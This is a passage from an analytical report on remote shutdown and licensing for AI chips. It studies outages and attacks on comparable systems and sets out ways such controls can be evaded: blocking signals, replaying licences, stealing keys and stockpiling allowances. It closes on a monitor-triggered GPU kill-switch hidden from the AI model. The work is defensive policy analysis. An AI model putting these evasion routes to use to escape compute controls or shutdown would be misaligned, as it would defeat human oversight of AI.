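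The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that the immobilisations at first looked like a system failure and stopped only when the dealership reset its passwords.

The comparison with AI chips holds well for attacks through the issuer's staff and their accounts. If one employee's password is enough to send a shutdown order, the strength of the signature on that order hardly matters. The comparison is weaker on damage, because the Texas intruder went through the list one car at a time and the dealer could reverse his commands after shutting him out.

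The attack on the satellite internet company Viasat on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, was faster and did more lasting harm. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that gives staff remote access to an internal network. They then reached the part of the network that controlled customers' modems and sent genuine management commands to many of them at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. Most of the modems lost outside Ukraine went offline within about 45 minutes.

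Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, later put the total at 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. In March 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal software distribution process, but in 2023 Colaluca said they had reached a server that delivered updates to the modems, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The route matters to a chip designer because secure boot would block unsigned malware but not a correctly authenticated command.

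A factory reset could in principle repair the modems, but Viasat often found it quicker to send new ones, and had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, which kept modems that had dropped off the network from rejoining it. CyberScoop reports that the flooding went on for several weeks. Thousands of modems never resumed operation.

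The Viasat attack is probably the best precedent for an attack on an issuer that can send orders to chips. One intrusion reached a large share of Viasat's modems without any physical access. Technicians could reach disabled AI chips more easily, because the chips sit together in data centres, whereas the modems were scattered across Europe. But a data centre operator is unlikely to have tens of thousands of spare AI chips to replace them.

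After the Viasat attack, the modems' owner could still reset them. Twelve years earlier, two Cambridge researchers had described how an attacker might remove that option. Britain was then planning to replace 47 million energy meters with smart meters that suppliers could switch off remotely, according to the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2010). In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria imagined an attacker who took over the central system, ordered every meter to cut the power, and then ordered the meters to change their cryptographic keys to a value only the attacker knew. The supplier's command to restore power would no longer work. They expected some homes to go without electricity for weeks, and replacing the meters to take years.

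The paper analyzes a plan and reports no such attack. But its reasoning applies to any chip that lets its issuer replace the public key stored inside it. A thief who could both stop the chip and change that key could lock out the legitimate issuer.

Anderson and Fuloria suggested several defences, and their paper is useful partly because it shows the difficulties with each:

- Another energy company could take over the meters if the first lost control of its key. But then a thief with the second company's key could use the same power to spread an attack, so they proposed requiring several companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together.
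- The regulator's equipment could normally limit such takeovers to a few thousand a day. This would contain an attack but also slow the rescue. At 4,000 a day, recovering the four million customers of one supplier would take 1,000 days, so somebody would need the authority to lift the limit.
- Householders could have a button to turn the power back on. The trouble is that the same switch enforces prepayment, so an unrestricted button would let people take electricity without paying for it. A chip with a local override has the same problem with smugglers.

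They also warned that other commands can have the same effect as switching off. For example, raising a prepayment customer's tariff to an enormous figure would use up the credit and cut the supply. Similarly, protecting only a chip's "shutdown" command would still let attackers use other commands, such as an order to run at 1% of normal speed or one that cancelled most of the remaining allowance.

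### Permission that stopped arriving

The closest recent parallel to an operating licence comes from drink-driving enforcement. Intoxalock, an Iowa company, makes devices that stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. They also contain a dead man's switch that stops the car from starting if the driver misses the deadline to have the device calibrated at a service centre. In some Connecticut cases, calibration is due every 25 to 30 days.

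Intoxalock, a vehicle breathalyzer company, suffered a cyberattack on 14 March 2026 and paused some of its systems as a precaution (CT Mirror, 2026). Service centres could no longer calibrate the devices. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) reports that one repair shop in Maine had a car park full of immobilised vehicles for at least a week. Intoxalock's outage log (2026) shows that service centres could grant 10-day extensions from 18 March, though not in every state, and that calibration resumed on 22 March.

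Nobody has published a reliable count of the stranded drivers. The company serves about 150,000 people in 46 states. It estimated that 7% to 10% of its 6,000 Connecticut customers, or 420 to 600 people, had come due for calibration during the disruption. The same share nationally would be 10,500 to 15,000, but calibration intervals vary between states and some of those drivers got extensions in time. Plaintiffs suing the company put the number in the tens of thousands. At the end of July the company was still working out how many customers the attack had affected, and a judge had paused the litigation until February 2027 (Kauffman, 2026, *Litigation grows against Iowa maker of ignition locks*).

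In *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S*, Landes reports that the company's spokesperson said the devices in the cars kept working throughout. But one of the lawsuits alleges that a car cut out while its owner was driving. If the company is right, the attackers stopped cars without tampering with any device or forging any message, just by making the company unwilling to keep its systems running. A licence issuer that discovered an intruder would likewise have to choose between signing licences on machines it no longer trusted and letting the chips' licences expire.

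The first extensions took four days partly because the company had to coordinate them with state regulators. On 17 March Oklahoma's regulator told drivers that they remained subject to the usual rules and should keep records of their attempts to get service (Oklahoma Board of Tests for Alcohol and Drug Influence, 2026, *Notice to IDAP Participants Regarding Intoxalock Ignition Interlock Service Disruption*). A chip issuer might likewise be able to send an emergency extension within minutes but lack the authority to do so.

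Chips that renewed their licences automatically over a network would recover from an outage faster than Intoxalock's customers, who had to visit a service centre. But Intoxalock's customers had different deadlines, so the eight-day outage affected only some of them. If an operator's chips all received their licences on the same day, an outage that prevented renewal would stop them all on the same day.

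A lost signal can also stop a device that needs no renewal. In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia cut out or would not start after their factory-fitted alarms lost their satellite connection, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). The alarm reportedly treats lost reception as a sign of jamming or theft and triggers the immobiliser (Ynet, *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*). Nobody has established why the connection failed.

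Such a rule is sensible because a car thief may well jam the signal, but the alarm can't distinguish jamming from an ordinary outage. A rule that stops any chip that can't prove its location would have the same weakness.

The Viasat attack affected a system with the opposite design, called fail-open, which keeps running when it loses contact. The attack cut the remote monitoring link to 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. In a statement carried by Evwind, Enercon said the turbines stayed in operation and regulated themselves automatically, although some news reports described them as malfunctioning. Reconnecting more than 95% of them took until 19 April, almost eight weeks, partly because many wind farms had no backup link (Evwind, *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*). A fleet of chips that stopped on losing contact might have been idle for much of that time.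 The turbines could keep running because their remote link was there for maintenance, but a chip designed the same way would let a smuggler avoid a remote shutdown by disconnecting it.

### Tampering that set off the shutdown

In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a Saudi refinery, which Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* identifies as the Petro Rabigh complex. They reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, which shut the plant down in an emergency, and installed malware called Triton from there. The FBI describes Triton as designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely, which would leave a plant running when it should stop.

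Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers carried out two automatic emergency shutdowns, according to allegations in an indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged*. Production stopped for more than a week, according to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques.

The controllers used triple redundancy, but the attackers still got in by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the firmware, as the manufacturer explained in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. The redundancy did help expose them, because investigators found that the controllers had shut down after a check comparing the code in redundant processors failed (Automation World, *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*). A more careful attacker might have passed that check, so the refinery may have escaped partly because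 of the attackers' mistakes.

An AI chip with a tamper response could behave in much the same way. A saboteur could deliberately set off its sensors, and would need less skill than a smuggler trying to remove the licence check, because even a botched attempt would be enough to stop the chip. Refinery engineers accept some false shutdowns because the alternative may be an explosion, but stopping a chip that is doing lawful work usually causes harm rather than preventing it.

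### A report that passed its check and was useless

The Clipper chip is the best-documented case of the opposite failure, in which a device keeps working after the control on it has failed. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while still letting investigators listen in. Before two Clipper chips could communicate, they exchanged a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that conversation (encrypted with another key held by the government), and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field that passed the checksum test, so in effect the chips could not be used without reporting.

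Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested this on a card that the National Security Agency had given him to experiment with, which contained a related chip. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the receiving chip could not confirm the other chip's serial number or the encrypted key, so it relied on the checksum alone. Because the checksum was 16 bits long, a random field would pass about once in 2^16 (65,536) tries, and a user could find one that passed by trial and error. The conversation would still be strongly encrypted, but the field would be useless to investigators.

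The US standards agency NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its basic objective of combining secure communications with lawful wiretaps. The design met that objective only for users who did not try to evade the wiretap. Blaze's method used only the chip's standard interface, and he considered the search a very minor obstacle even with the computers of the time.

His arithmetic does not apply to modern attestation, because forging a typical digital signature by the best known methods takes around 2^128 operations, far beyond any computer. But in both systems, a report can pass a check and still be useless. The receiving chip could check only whether the field looked right, and the government could discover that the field was useless only when it tried to decrypt a particular call. Similarly, a location report with a valid signature is useless if the chip signed a false measurement.

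### A faulty update that nobody intended

A faulty update can cause a mass shutdown without an attacker. The American security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs on its customers' Windows computers and receives frequent updates. On 19 July 2024, it released an update that caused a memory error and crashed the machines that loaded it. The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it reached about 8.5 million devices in that time, as reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* (2024). That was under 1% of all Windows machines.

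Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but many of the others kept crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages compare the number of sensors online with the number the week before the fault, so they include computers that never crashed. The affected computers must have recovered more slowly than the percentages suggest.

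CrowdStrike's faulty update is a close comparison for chip firmware, and it is directly relevant to CNAS's proposal for updates that owners cannot refuse. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March that did not catch the fault in July's content. A chipmaker could make the same mistake, and its chips might be harder to repair if the fault lay in the code that installs updates. Operators who could delay an update on some machines for a day would have an advantage that many CrowdStrike customers lacked, but those machines would stay exposed to known flaws for a day longer.

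### Whether remote disabling reduces theft

Smartphones provide the main evidence that a remote lock can do some good. In September 2013 Apple added Activation Lock, which lets owners make a stolen iPhone useless to the thief. Officials quoted in NDTV's *Smartphone Thefts Drop in London and US With Anti-Theft Kill Switches* credited the lock with cutting iPhone thefts over the next 12 months by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York.

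Some of the 40% fall in iPhone thefts reported in headlines would probably have happened anyway. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22%, and those involving smartphones by 27%. If iPhone thefts had followed the general trend, there would have been 78 for every 100 before. There were 60, about 23% fewer than the trend would predict, which is still a substantial effect. For smartphones as a whole, the same calculation gives only 6%.

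Thieves may also have switched targets. Thefts of Samsung products rose while robberies of Apple products fell, and New York's attorney general concluded that criminals had learned to look for phones without the lock (WBUR, 2014, *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft*). If only some AI chips had a shutdown feature, smugglers could similarly switch to chips without one.

Remote locks are also harder to secure on AI chips than on phones, because the person holding the chip may be the one the lock is meant to stop. A phone's owner controls the lock and wants it to work, and the thief usually hopes for a quick sale. The theft figures leave out people mistakenly locked out of their own phones, so they measure the benefit of remote disabling but not the harm.

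## Choosing what a chip does when no signal arrives

Most phone buyers want a phone that can go online, so a remote lock destroys much of a stolen phone's value. But a data centre can train a model on AI chips for months without any outside connection. Someone who wants to escape a shutdown order can unplug the network cable or shield the chips from radio signals and lose very little, without having to forge a signature or open a chip.

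Blocking the signal is the easiest way to defeat a shutdown order, so the designer has to decide what the chip does when no signal arrives. A fail-open chip keeps running, and a fail-closed chip stops.

### Why Petrie's chips stop by default

In September 2025, James Petrie argued in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that each AI chip has to be fail-closed, with a dead man's switch that stops it working when no signal arrives. The chips an issuer most wants to stop may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and offline, where no "off" signal can reliably reach them.

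A fail-open chip stops only if its owner lets the shutdown order in. Better cryptography doesn't change this, because the owner can block the order without breaking the cryptography. It also doesn't help much if the owner has to stay online, because a cloud company could let its customers' traffic through and discard only the shutdown orders. Most owners who would let the order in would probably also obey a written order to shut down.

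If chips stop working when no new licence arrives, anyone who cuts the network for long enough can stop lawful users' chips. CNAS doesn't advocate a power to shut chips down at will, and points out that licensing doesn't imply one. It says licensing could be consistent and predictable for the user. An owner could see when a licence was due to expire, but couldn't predict when an attacker would block the next one.

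### Web browsers faced the same choice

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to it. The certificate expires on a fixed date, but the organisation that issued it can revoke it early if someone steals the site's private key. Browsers used to check with that organisation whether it had revoked a certificate, and they usually accepted the certificate if no answer came.

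This fail-open check gave little protection against the attack it was meant for. A thief who uses a stolen key to impersonate a website usually controls part of the victim's connection, and can therefore block the revocation check. Google turned the check off by default in Chrome in 2012. With a fail-closed check, a fault in one issuer's servers could have made huge numbers of legitimate websites unreachable.

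The industry has instead moved towards shorter-lived certificates, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless even if no revocation gets through. The maximum lifetime of a public website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. Petrie arrived at licences by the same reasoning.

Expiry can cause outages even when there is no attack, as two cases from 2018 show. In December, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on Britain's O2 network for most of a day. Earlier that year, another expired certificate stopped Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets around the world. The headsets' update software depended on the same certificate, so it couldn't deliver the fix, and owners had to install it by hand.

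A chip designer can avoid the Oculus problem by keeping the part of the chip that accepts licences working after everything else has stopped. Automatic renewal would prevent most failures caused by someone forgetting to renew, but it can't deliver a licence over a blocked connection.

### How the usage allowance works

Petrie's 2025 design gives each of the chip's many licence-checking blocks a counter called the usage allowance. It works as follows:

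1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The chip can request a licence but can't do useful work.
2. When a valid licence arrives, the block raises the allowance by a specified amount.
3. Each operation that the block authorises lowers the allowance by one.
4. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic it controls, which the chip needs in order to compute correctly.

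If its licence is missing, the chip stops in the same way whether the issuer refused to renew it, went bankrupt or lost its internet connection.

The allowance measures work rather than time, so an operator who is cut off can make it last longer by pausing less urgent jobs. But a thief can also save the allowance for later by leaving the chip powered on and idle. A licence with an expiry date would run out in the meantime, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't stop or set back.

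Petrie's earlier firmware design, from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), counts clock cycles instead of operations. Every AI chip can already track clock cycles, which correspond closely to time in use. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 6.8 days on a chip running constantly at 1.7 GHz.

The firmware checks the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence at start-up and whenever the chip's allowance of cycles runs out. If it finds one, it records the licence as used, adds the licence's cycles to the meter and lets the chip run. If it finds none, the chip reports an error, requests more licences and does not compute until one arrives.

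| | 2024 firmware design | 2025 design with embedded blocks |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Clock cycles | Operations |
| Licences held in reserve | Ideally several, stored on the chip | None in the main design, because each licence must answer a fresh nonce |
| After a power cut | Loses the rest of the current licence, then loads the next one | Starts at zero and needs a new licence |
| Main weakness during an emergency | Owners can stockpile licences | A power cut stops the chip if the network is also down |

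The 2025 design is much harder to bypass physically, but the 2024 design is better at surviving an outage because it can hold spare licences. Those spares would also keep a diverted chip running. Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

Both designs build on RAND's scheme. O'Gara and colleagues explain that RAND divided licensing into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The throttling action is what the chip does when the licence runs out. The meter could measure energy, memory transfers or traffic between chips, for example, instead of cycles or operations.

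Who exhausts their licence first during an outage depends partly on what the licence measures. Training a large model requires heavy traffic between chips, while a small model can run on one chip with hardly any. If the licence limited that traffic, a hospital running a small model could keep going much longer than a training cluster, but a smuggler running a small model could too.

### How long a licence should last

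*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last long enough, for example several days, for operators to restore communication by another route. Suppose a licence lets a chip run at full load for seven days and the chip renews it every day. The time left on the licence then falls from seven days just after a renewal to six just before the next. A blockade must therefore last more than six days to stop any chip, and after seven days it has stopped them all. A chip diverted just after a renewal can run for up to seven days.

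If a licence lasts *L* days and the chip renews it every *r* days, a blockade must last longer than *L* − *r* days to stop the chip. A diverted chip can run for up to *L* days after its last renewal.

| Licence period | Renewal | Blockade must last more than | Diverted chip can run for up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Hourly | 23 hours | 1 day |
| 2 days | Daily | 1 day | 2 days |
| 7 days | Daily | 6 days | 7 days |
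| 14 days | Daily | 13 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | Daily | 59 days | 60 days |

Each day added to the licence period gives lawful users one more day of protection and a smuggler one more day of use. Renewing more often narrows the gap between the two periods, but can't make the protection last longer than the smuggler's use. Frequent renewal also reveals problems earlier. An operator whose daily renewal fails has about six days to fix the problem, while one who waits until the last day to renew has almost no time.

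The outages described earlier suggest roughly how long licences would have to last. A seven-day licence would expire during a disruption as long as Intoxalock's, which lasted eight days. Licences would have to last about 55 days to cover a disruption as long as the Enercon turbines' loss of contact, which lasted almost eight weeks.

The harm that diverted chips can do in that time depends on how many there are. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100 training a large model, 10,000 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in seven days. That is about a quarter of the 10^25 operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In 60 days, the chips would perform about twice the EU figure.

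Shortening the licence period helps less if the issuer is slow to discover the diversion, because the issuer will keep renewing the licences until then. If discovery takes *d* days and each licence lasts *L* days, the diverted chip can run for up to *d* + *L* days. With an inspection every 90 days, reducing the licence period from seven days to one would reduce the maximum from 97 days to 91, which hardly seems worth the extra risk to lawful users. If the issuer usually learned of a diversion within a day, the same change would reduce the maximum from eight days to two.

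A short licence period is most valuable in an emergency that the issuer already knows about. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a pause button that governments could use to halt dangerous AI development. If chips had seven-day licences renewed daily, they would keep running for nearly a week after the button was pressed. An issuer could give shorter licences to large training clusters than to users such as hospitals, but it would have to know which chips were where.

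All these figures assume that a chip never holds more than one licence period's worth of work. The 2025 design doesn't guarantee this, because each licence adds to the existing allowance. If a chip received seven days' worth every day and used one, it would have about six months' worth in reserve after a month. To prevent this, the issuer could add only what the chip had used, or the chip could cap its stored allowance at seven days' worth. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard, a maximum built into the silicon that no licence can exceed.

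### A power cut removes the protection

In Petrie's 2025 design, the six-day margin lasts only while the chip has power. Suppose a data centre loses its network connection on Monday and its electricity for one minute on Tuesday. When the power returns, every affected chip starts with an allowance of zero and can't obtain a licence. The chips stay idle until someone restores communication, even though they had more than four days of work left before the power cut.

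An attacker who could interrupt both services would not need to keep up a blockade for six days. Batteries and generators protect most data centres from short power cuts, but an intruder in the management software may be able to power-cycle the machines without touching the electricity supply. Both services can also fail together by accident, for instance in a storm.

Even ordinary restarts would gradually stop chips during a long outage. Suppose each chip loses power for repairs or maintenance at random times, on average once every 30 days. After six days without a network, the share still running would be *e*<sup>−6/30</sup>, or about 82%. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, about 1,800 would have stopped before any licence had run out. Operators could postpone planned maintenance during an outage, but not repairs to machines that had crashed.

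Some defences against tampering have the same effect as a power cut. The 2025 design could include detectors that reset the allowance when they sense an attempt to disturb the chip's voltage. In the 2024 design, the chip could discard the rest of its licence if two meters gave different readings. If either defence were triggered by mistake during a network outage, a lawful user would be left with a stopped chip or one fewer licence.

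The chip could save the allowance in memory that keeps its contents without power, but an owner who could write to that memory could copy the contents while the allowance was full and restore them whenever it ran low. Petrie therefore accepts that the 2024 design loses the unused part of a licence when the chip powers off. A small protected battery could keep the counter powered instead, but it could wear out or an attacker could disconnect it.

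Splitting the reserve into smaller licences reduces the loss from a power cut. A chip running the 2024 firmware could store seven one-day licences instead of one seven-day licence, and would then lose at most one day per power cut. Repeated power cuts would still use up the whole reserve. The chip also has to record each used licence permanently, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for this. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would last just over three months with daily licences, or nearly two years with weekly ones.

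New chips could have more room for a permanent counter. One variant in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses such a counter instead of a random nonce, and would need about 2,000 bits per block for five years of daily licences. Because the counter's next value is predictable, an issuer could sign a licence in advance for the operator to use after a power cut. A smuggler who obtained that licence could use it too, so it should count towards the total that the chip may hold.

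### Getting a licence through by another route

A backup connection lets lawful users keep a short licence period and still keep their chips running through a network outage. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests satellite links for emergencies, and these could handle the small amount of data involved. At 10 kilobytes per chip, requests from 10,000 chips would total 100 megabytes, which a link of one megabit a second could send in about 13 minutes. The licences sent back would be perhaps four times as large, because a typical signature is 64 bytes and a nonce only 16, so the whole exchange would take just over an hour.

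The main costs are buying the equipment, testing it regularly and defending another way into the data centre. The backup must also have different weak points from the main connection. The attack on Viasat shows that an attacker who plans for a satellite link may be able to disable it. A backup won't help if the issuer can't sign licences.

The *flex HEGs memo* suggests renewing a chip's compliance firmware through periodic broadcasts. A data centre that allowed no data out could also receive licences by broadcast, but only if the design didn't require each chip to send a nonce first. A single broadcast that renewed every chip would also renew stolen ones, so the issuer would have to address licences to individual chips.

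People can also carry licences by hand. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that some AI systems have no lasting network connection and that hardware governance can accommodate them. Hand delivery is simplest with the 2024 design, because a chip's device ID never changes. The operator of an isolated data centre can send the regulator a list of IDs by email or through a web portal, then bring back several weeks' worth of licences.

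With nonces, somebody has to carry the requests out and bring the licences back while the chips stay powered on, because a restart would erase the nonces and make the new licences useless. A two-day round trip fits within a six-day margin, but after a power cut the chips would be idle for those two days. Each delivery could also bring malware into an isolated network, so the operator would need to inspect the storage device before connecting it.

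### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

A designer can also make an expired licence less damaging by slowing the chip instead of shutting it down, as RAND's scheme does with its 1% fallback. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because not every threat requires one and it disrupts other work on the same system. Their argument is stronger when a licence fails to arrive, because the cause may be a broken cable rather than wrongdoing by the owner.

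A fallback to 1% of normal speed gives a smuggler very little. Ten thousand diverted chips would do as much work as 100 normal ones. They would need 700 days to do the work they could do in the last seven days of a full-speed licence, so shortening the licence by one day would deprive the smuggler of more computing than replacing the fallback with a complete shutdown.

A chip slowed this much wouldn't be much use to a lawful user either. A reply that normally takes two seconds would take more than three minutes, so a business that sells access to its models would in effect be closed. The user could still save unfinished work and run diagnostic checks, which may prevent some of the damage an abrupt stop causes.

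A higher fallback speed would help lawful users more. At 10% of full speed, an operator could keep its most important services running, but 10,000 diverted chips would do the work of 1,000 for as long as they lasted. In 70 days, they would do as much computing as they did at full speed in the last week of their licence.

A gradual slowdown is probably a better compromise. Suppose a chip runs at full speed for seven days after its last renewal, at half speed for the next seven, and at 1% after that. During a ten-day blockade, a lawful operator would have six or seven days at full speed and then three or four at half speed. Compared with a seven-day licence, a smuggler would gain the equivalent of three and a half extra days of full-speed work before the chip dropped to 1%, half as much as a 14-day licence would add. The chip must keep measuring time or work after its licence expires. A power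 cut must not restart the half-speed week, or a smuggler could run the chip at half speed forever by switching it off and on.

O'Gara and colleagues mention that the chip could instead restrict only certain functions. For example, it could keep computing at full speed but limit its communication with other chips. A lawful operator could still serve models that fit on a few chips, while nobody could use a large cluster to train a new one. This would be a poor defence against smugglers whose customers mainly want to run existing models. It would suit a treaty that limited only large training runs, because a blockade could delay lawful training without shutting down the services people use every day.

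## Authenticating shutdown orders and licences, and protecting the signing keys

Licences and shutdown orders usually reach a chip through its owner's computers and network, and whoever controls those machines can copy, delay or alter them. The chip therefore has to check every message before acting on it. Even perfect checks would accept a forgery signed with a stolen key, so the issuer's security matters as much as the chip's.

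### What a chip has to check

A chip has to establish who signed a message, whether the message is meant for this particular chip, and whether it is fresh. A smart-meter protocol that Anderson and Fuloria sketched in 2010 shows why freshness matters. The electricity supplier uses a secret key it shares with the meter to authenticate one message that switches the supply off and another that switches it on with 100 kWh of credit. Neither message contains a sequence number or a date, so in the protocol as sketched, a customer could record the second message and replay it for free electricity. An attacker who had recorded the first could replay it years later to switch the customer off again.

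The chip should also check the contents of a validly signed message. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware rejects a licence with an unreasonable allowance, such as a negative number. The signed text should also state the message type, so that nobody can use a signature on one type of message as approval for another.

The chip must finish all these checks before any part of the message takes effect. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that applies this rule to individual computing jobs on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. An accelerator normally receives each job as 12 separate settings, such as memory addresses and a start command. Here, a separate authority encrypts and authenticates all the settings together with a sequence number, and the gate holds them back until it has checked everything.

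El-Hadedy used a software model to compare checking the whole job with checking each setting separately. In 11,000 attempts, the model joined the beginning of one approved job to the end of another. With separate checks, the accelerator started an unapproved combination in 8,000 of those attempts. Checking the whole job let none through. On real hardware, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and refused all 14,700 altered or repeated ones.

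Those 14,700 attempts repeated only seven kinds of attack, so they provide little evidence about how the gate would handle other kinds. El-Hadedy partly addressed this by proving mathematically that the gate's release logic works for every possible input. Neither the tests nor the proof covered physical attacks.

The gate records a sequence number as used before it releases the job. If a chip does the same with licences, nobody can use a licence twice, although the owner loses one if the power fails at the wrong moment. Shutdown orders need the steps reversed. If the chip recorded the order as used and then lost power before stopping, the order would no longer work and the chip would start up again as normal. The chip should first save the fact that it has been told to stop, and then record the order's number as used.

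### Nonces and counters

A chip can check that a licence is fresh by using either a nonce or a counter. A nonce doesn't work for shutdown orders, because the chip would have to send it out first and an owner who feared a shutdown would block the nonce. Orders therefore need a counter or a date, and a date requires a clock that the owner can't set back.

An attacker who can make a chip's random-number generator repeat earlier outputs can reuse old licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that interfering with one isn't enough.

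An attacker who can restore a chip's counter to an earlier value gets the same result. Storing the counter in one-way fuses prevents this, but the chip needs a high-voltage supply to blow a fuse. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that an attacker might disable that supply, so the chip should confirm that the fuse has blown before it accepts the licence.

If the signing key leaks, a thief could also sign one message with the highest number the counter can hold, and the chip would then reject every genuine message as too old. Limiting how far a single message can advance the counter would slow this attack. El-Hadedy's gate accepts any higher number, but its counter returns to zero at each reset, when trusted software also loads a new key. Relying on resets in this way wouldn't be safe on a smuggled chip, because its owner controls them.

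Two random nonces could also match by chance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the probability that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier licence at about 10<sup>−25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. But the factors it lists give a tenth of that number:

1,000 blocks per chip × 1 million chips × 2 licences a day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

Dividing 3.65 trillion by 2<sup>128</sup> gives a probability of about 10<sup>−26</sup>. The published total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a number the paper uses elsewhere. Both figures are for a single new nonce matching an earlier one. The probability that any two of the 3.65 trillion nonces match is higher, about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. All of these probabilities are negligible.

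A faulty nonce generator is a much more realistic danger. Suppose a defect left only 32 bits of each nonce unpredictable, allowing 4.3 billion values. A block with 3,650 old licences would produce a nonce matching one of them about once in 1.2 million attempts, or every two weeks at one attempt a second. If blocks also accepted licences issued to other chips, an attacker who had collected all 3.65 trillion licences would almost always have one that matched. It is therefore worth including the device ID in the licence, even when the nonce seems to make it unnecessary.

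### Public keys and shared secrets

With public-key signatures, an owner who opens the chip finds no secret that would help forge a licence, but could try to replace the issuer's public key. O'Gara and colleagues propose storing that key in memory that nobody can modify, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building it into the circuit itself.

The main long-term risk is that a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. An attacker could then sign messages for every chip that trusted the key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends using quantum-resistant algorithms in some blocks.

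The alternative is a secret key that the issuer and the chip share. The calculations are simpler, and the standard ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. But the issuer creates messages with the same key the chip uses to check them, so an owner who extracts it from the chip can forge them. If every chip had the same key, someone who extracted it from one chip could forge messages to all of them. If each chip has its own key, the issuer has to keep a database of every chip's secret, and stealing that database would be as damaging as stealing a signing key.

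| What the attacker breaks | Effect on licences | Effect on shutdown orders |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | Old licences work again | None, because orders don't use nonces |
| Counter memory | Old licences work again | Old orders work again |
| Public key stored on one chip | Attacker can license that chip | Attacker can stop that chip, or make it ignore genuine orders |
| Secret unique to one chip | Attacker can license that chip | Attacker can stop that chip |
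| Secret shared by all chips | Attacker can license every chip | Attacker can stop every chip |
| Issuer's private key | Attacker can license every chip that trusts it | Attacker can stop every chip that trusts it |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design that combines the two methods, using public keys to set up connections between chips and faster shared keys for the data itself. Each sender gives all its receivers the same key, so one compromised receiver could impersonate the sender. To reduce this risk, the sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent.

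*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also outlines a block that uses no cryptography. The chip and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the chip picks at random. An eavesdropper who saw 100 licences over five years would know about half the bits, and so would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new licence. The paper estimates that this would take roughly a year, because the block imposes a one-second delay on each guess.

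That estimate holds only if the block repeats the same request after a wrong guess. If it chose a new set of 50 bits each time, some sets would consist mostly of bits the attacker already knew. The average attack would then need about 1.8 million guesses, or six weeks at two seconds each. The block would need a larger secret or longer delays, although an attacker would still have to defeat the chip's other kinds of block.

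### A shutdown circuit in two open GPU designs

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted outside monitor sends it a valid trigger. The circuit detects the trigger, a 64-byte message, in the data that the GPU writes to memory, at a point invisible to the operating system and the AI model. It then authenticates the message using a secret key and a replay counter.

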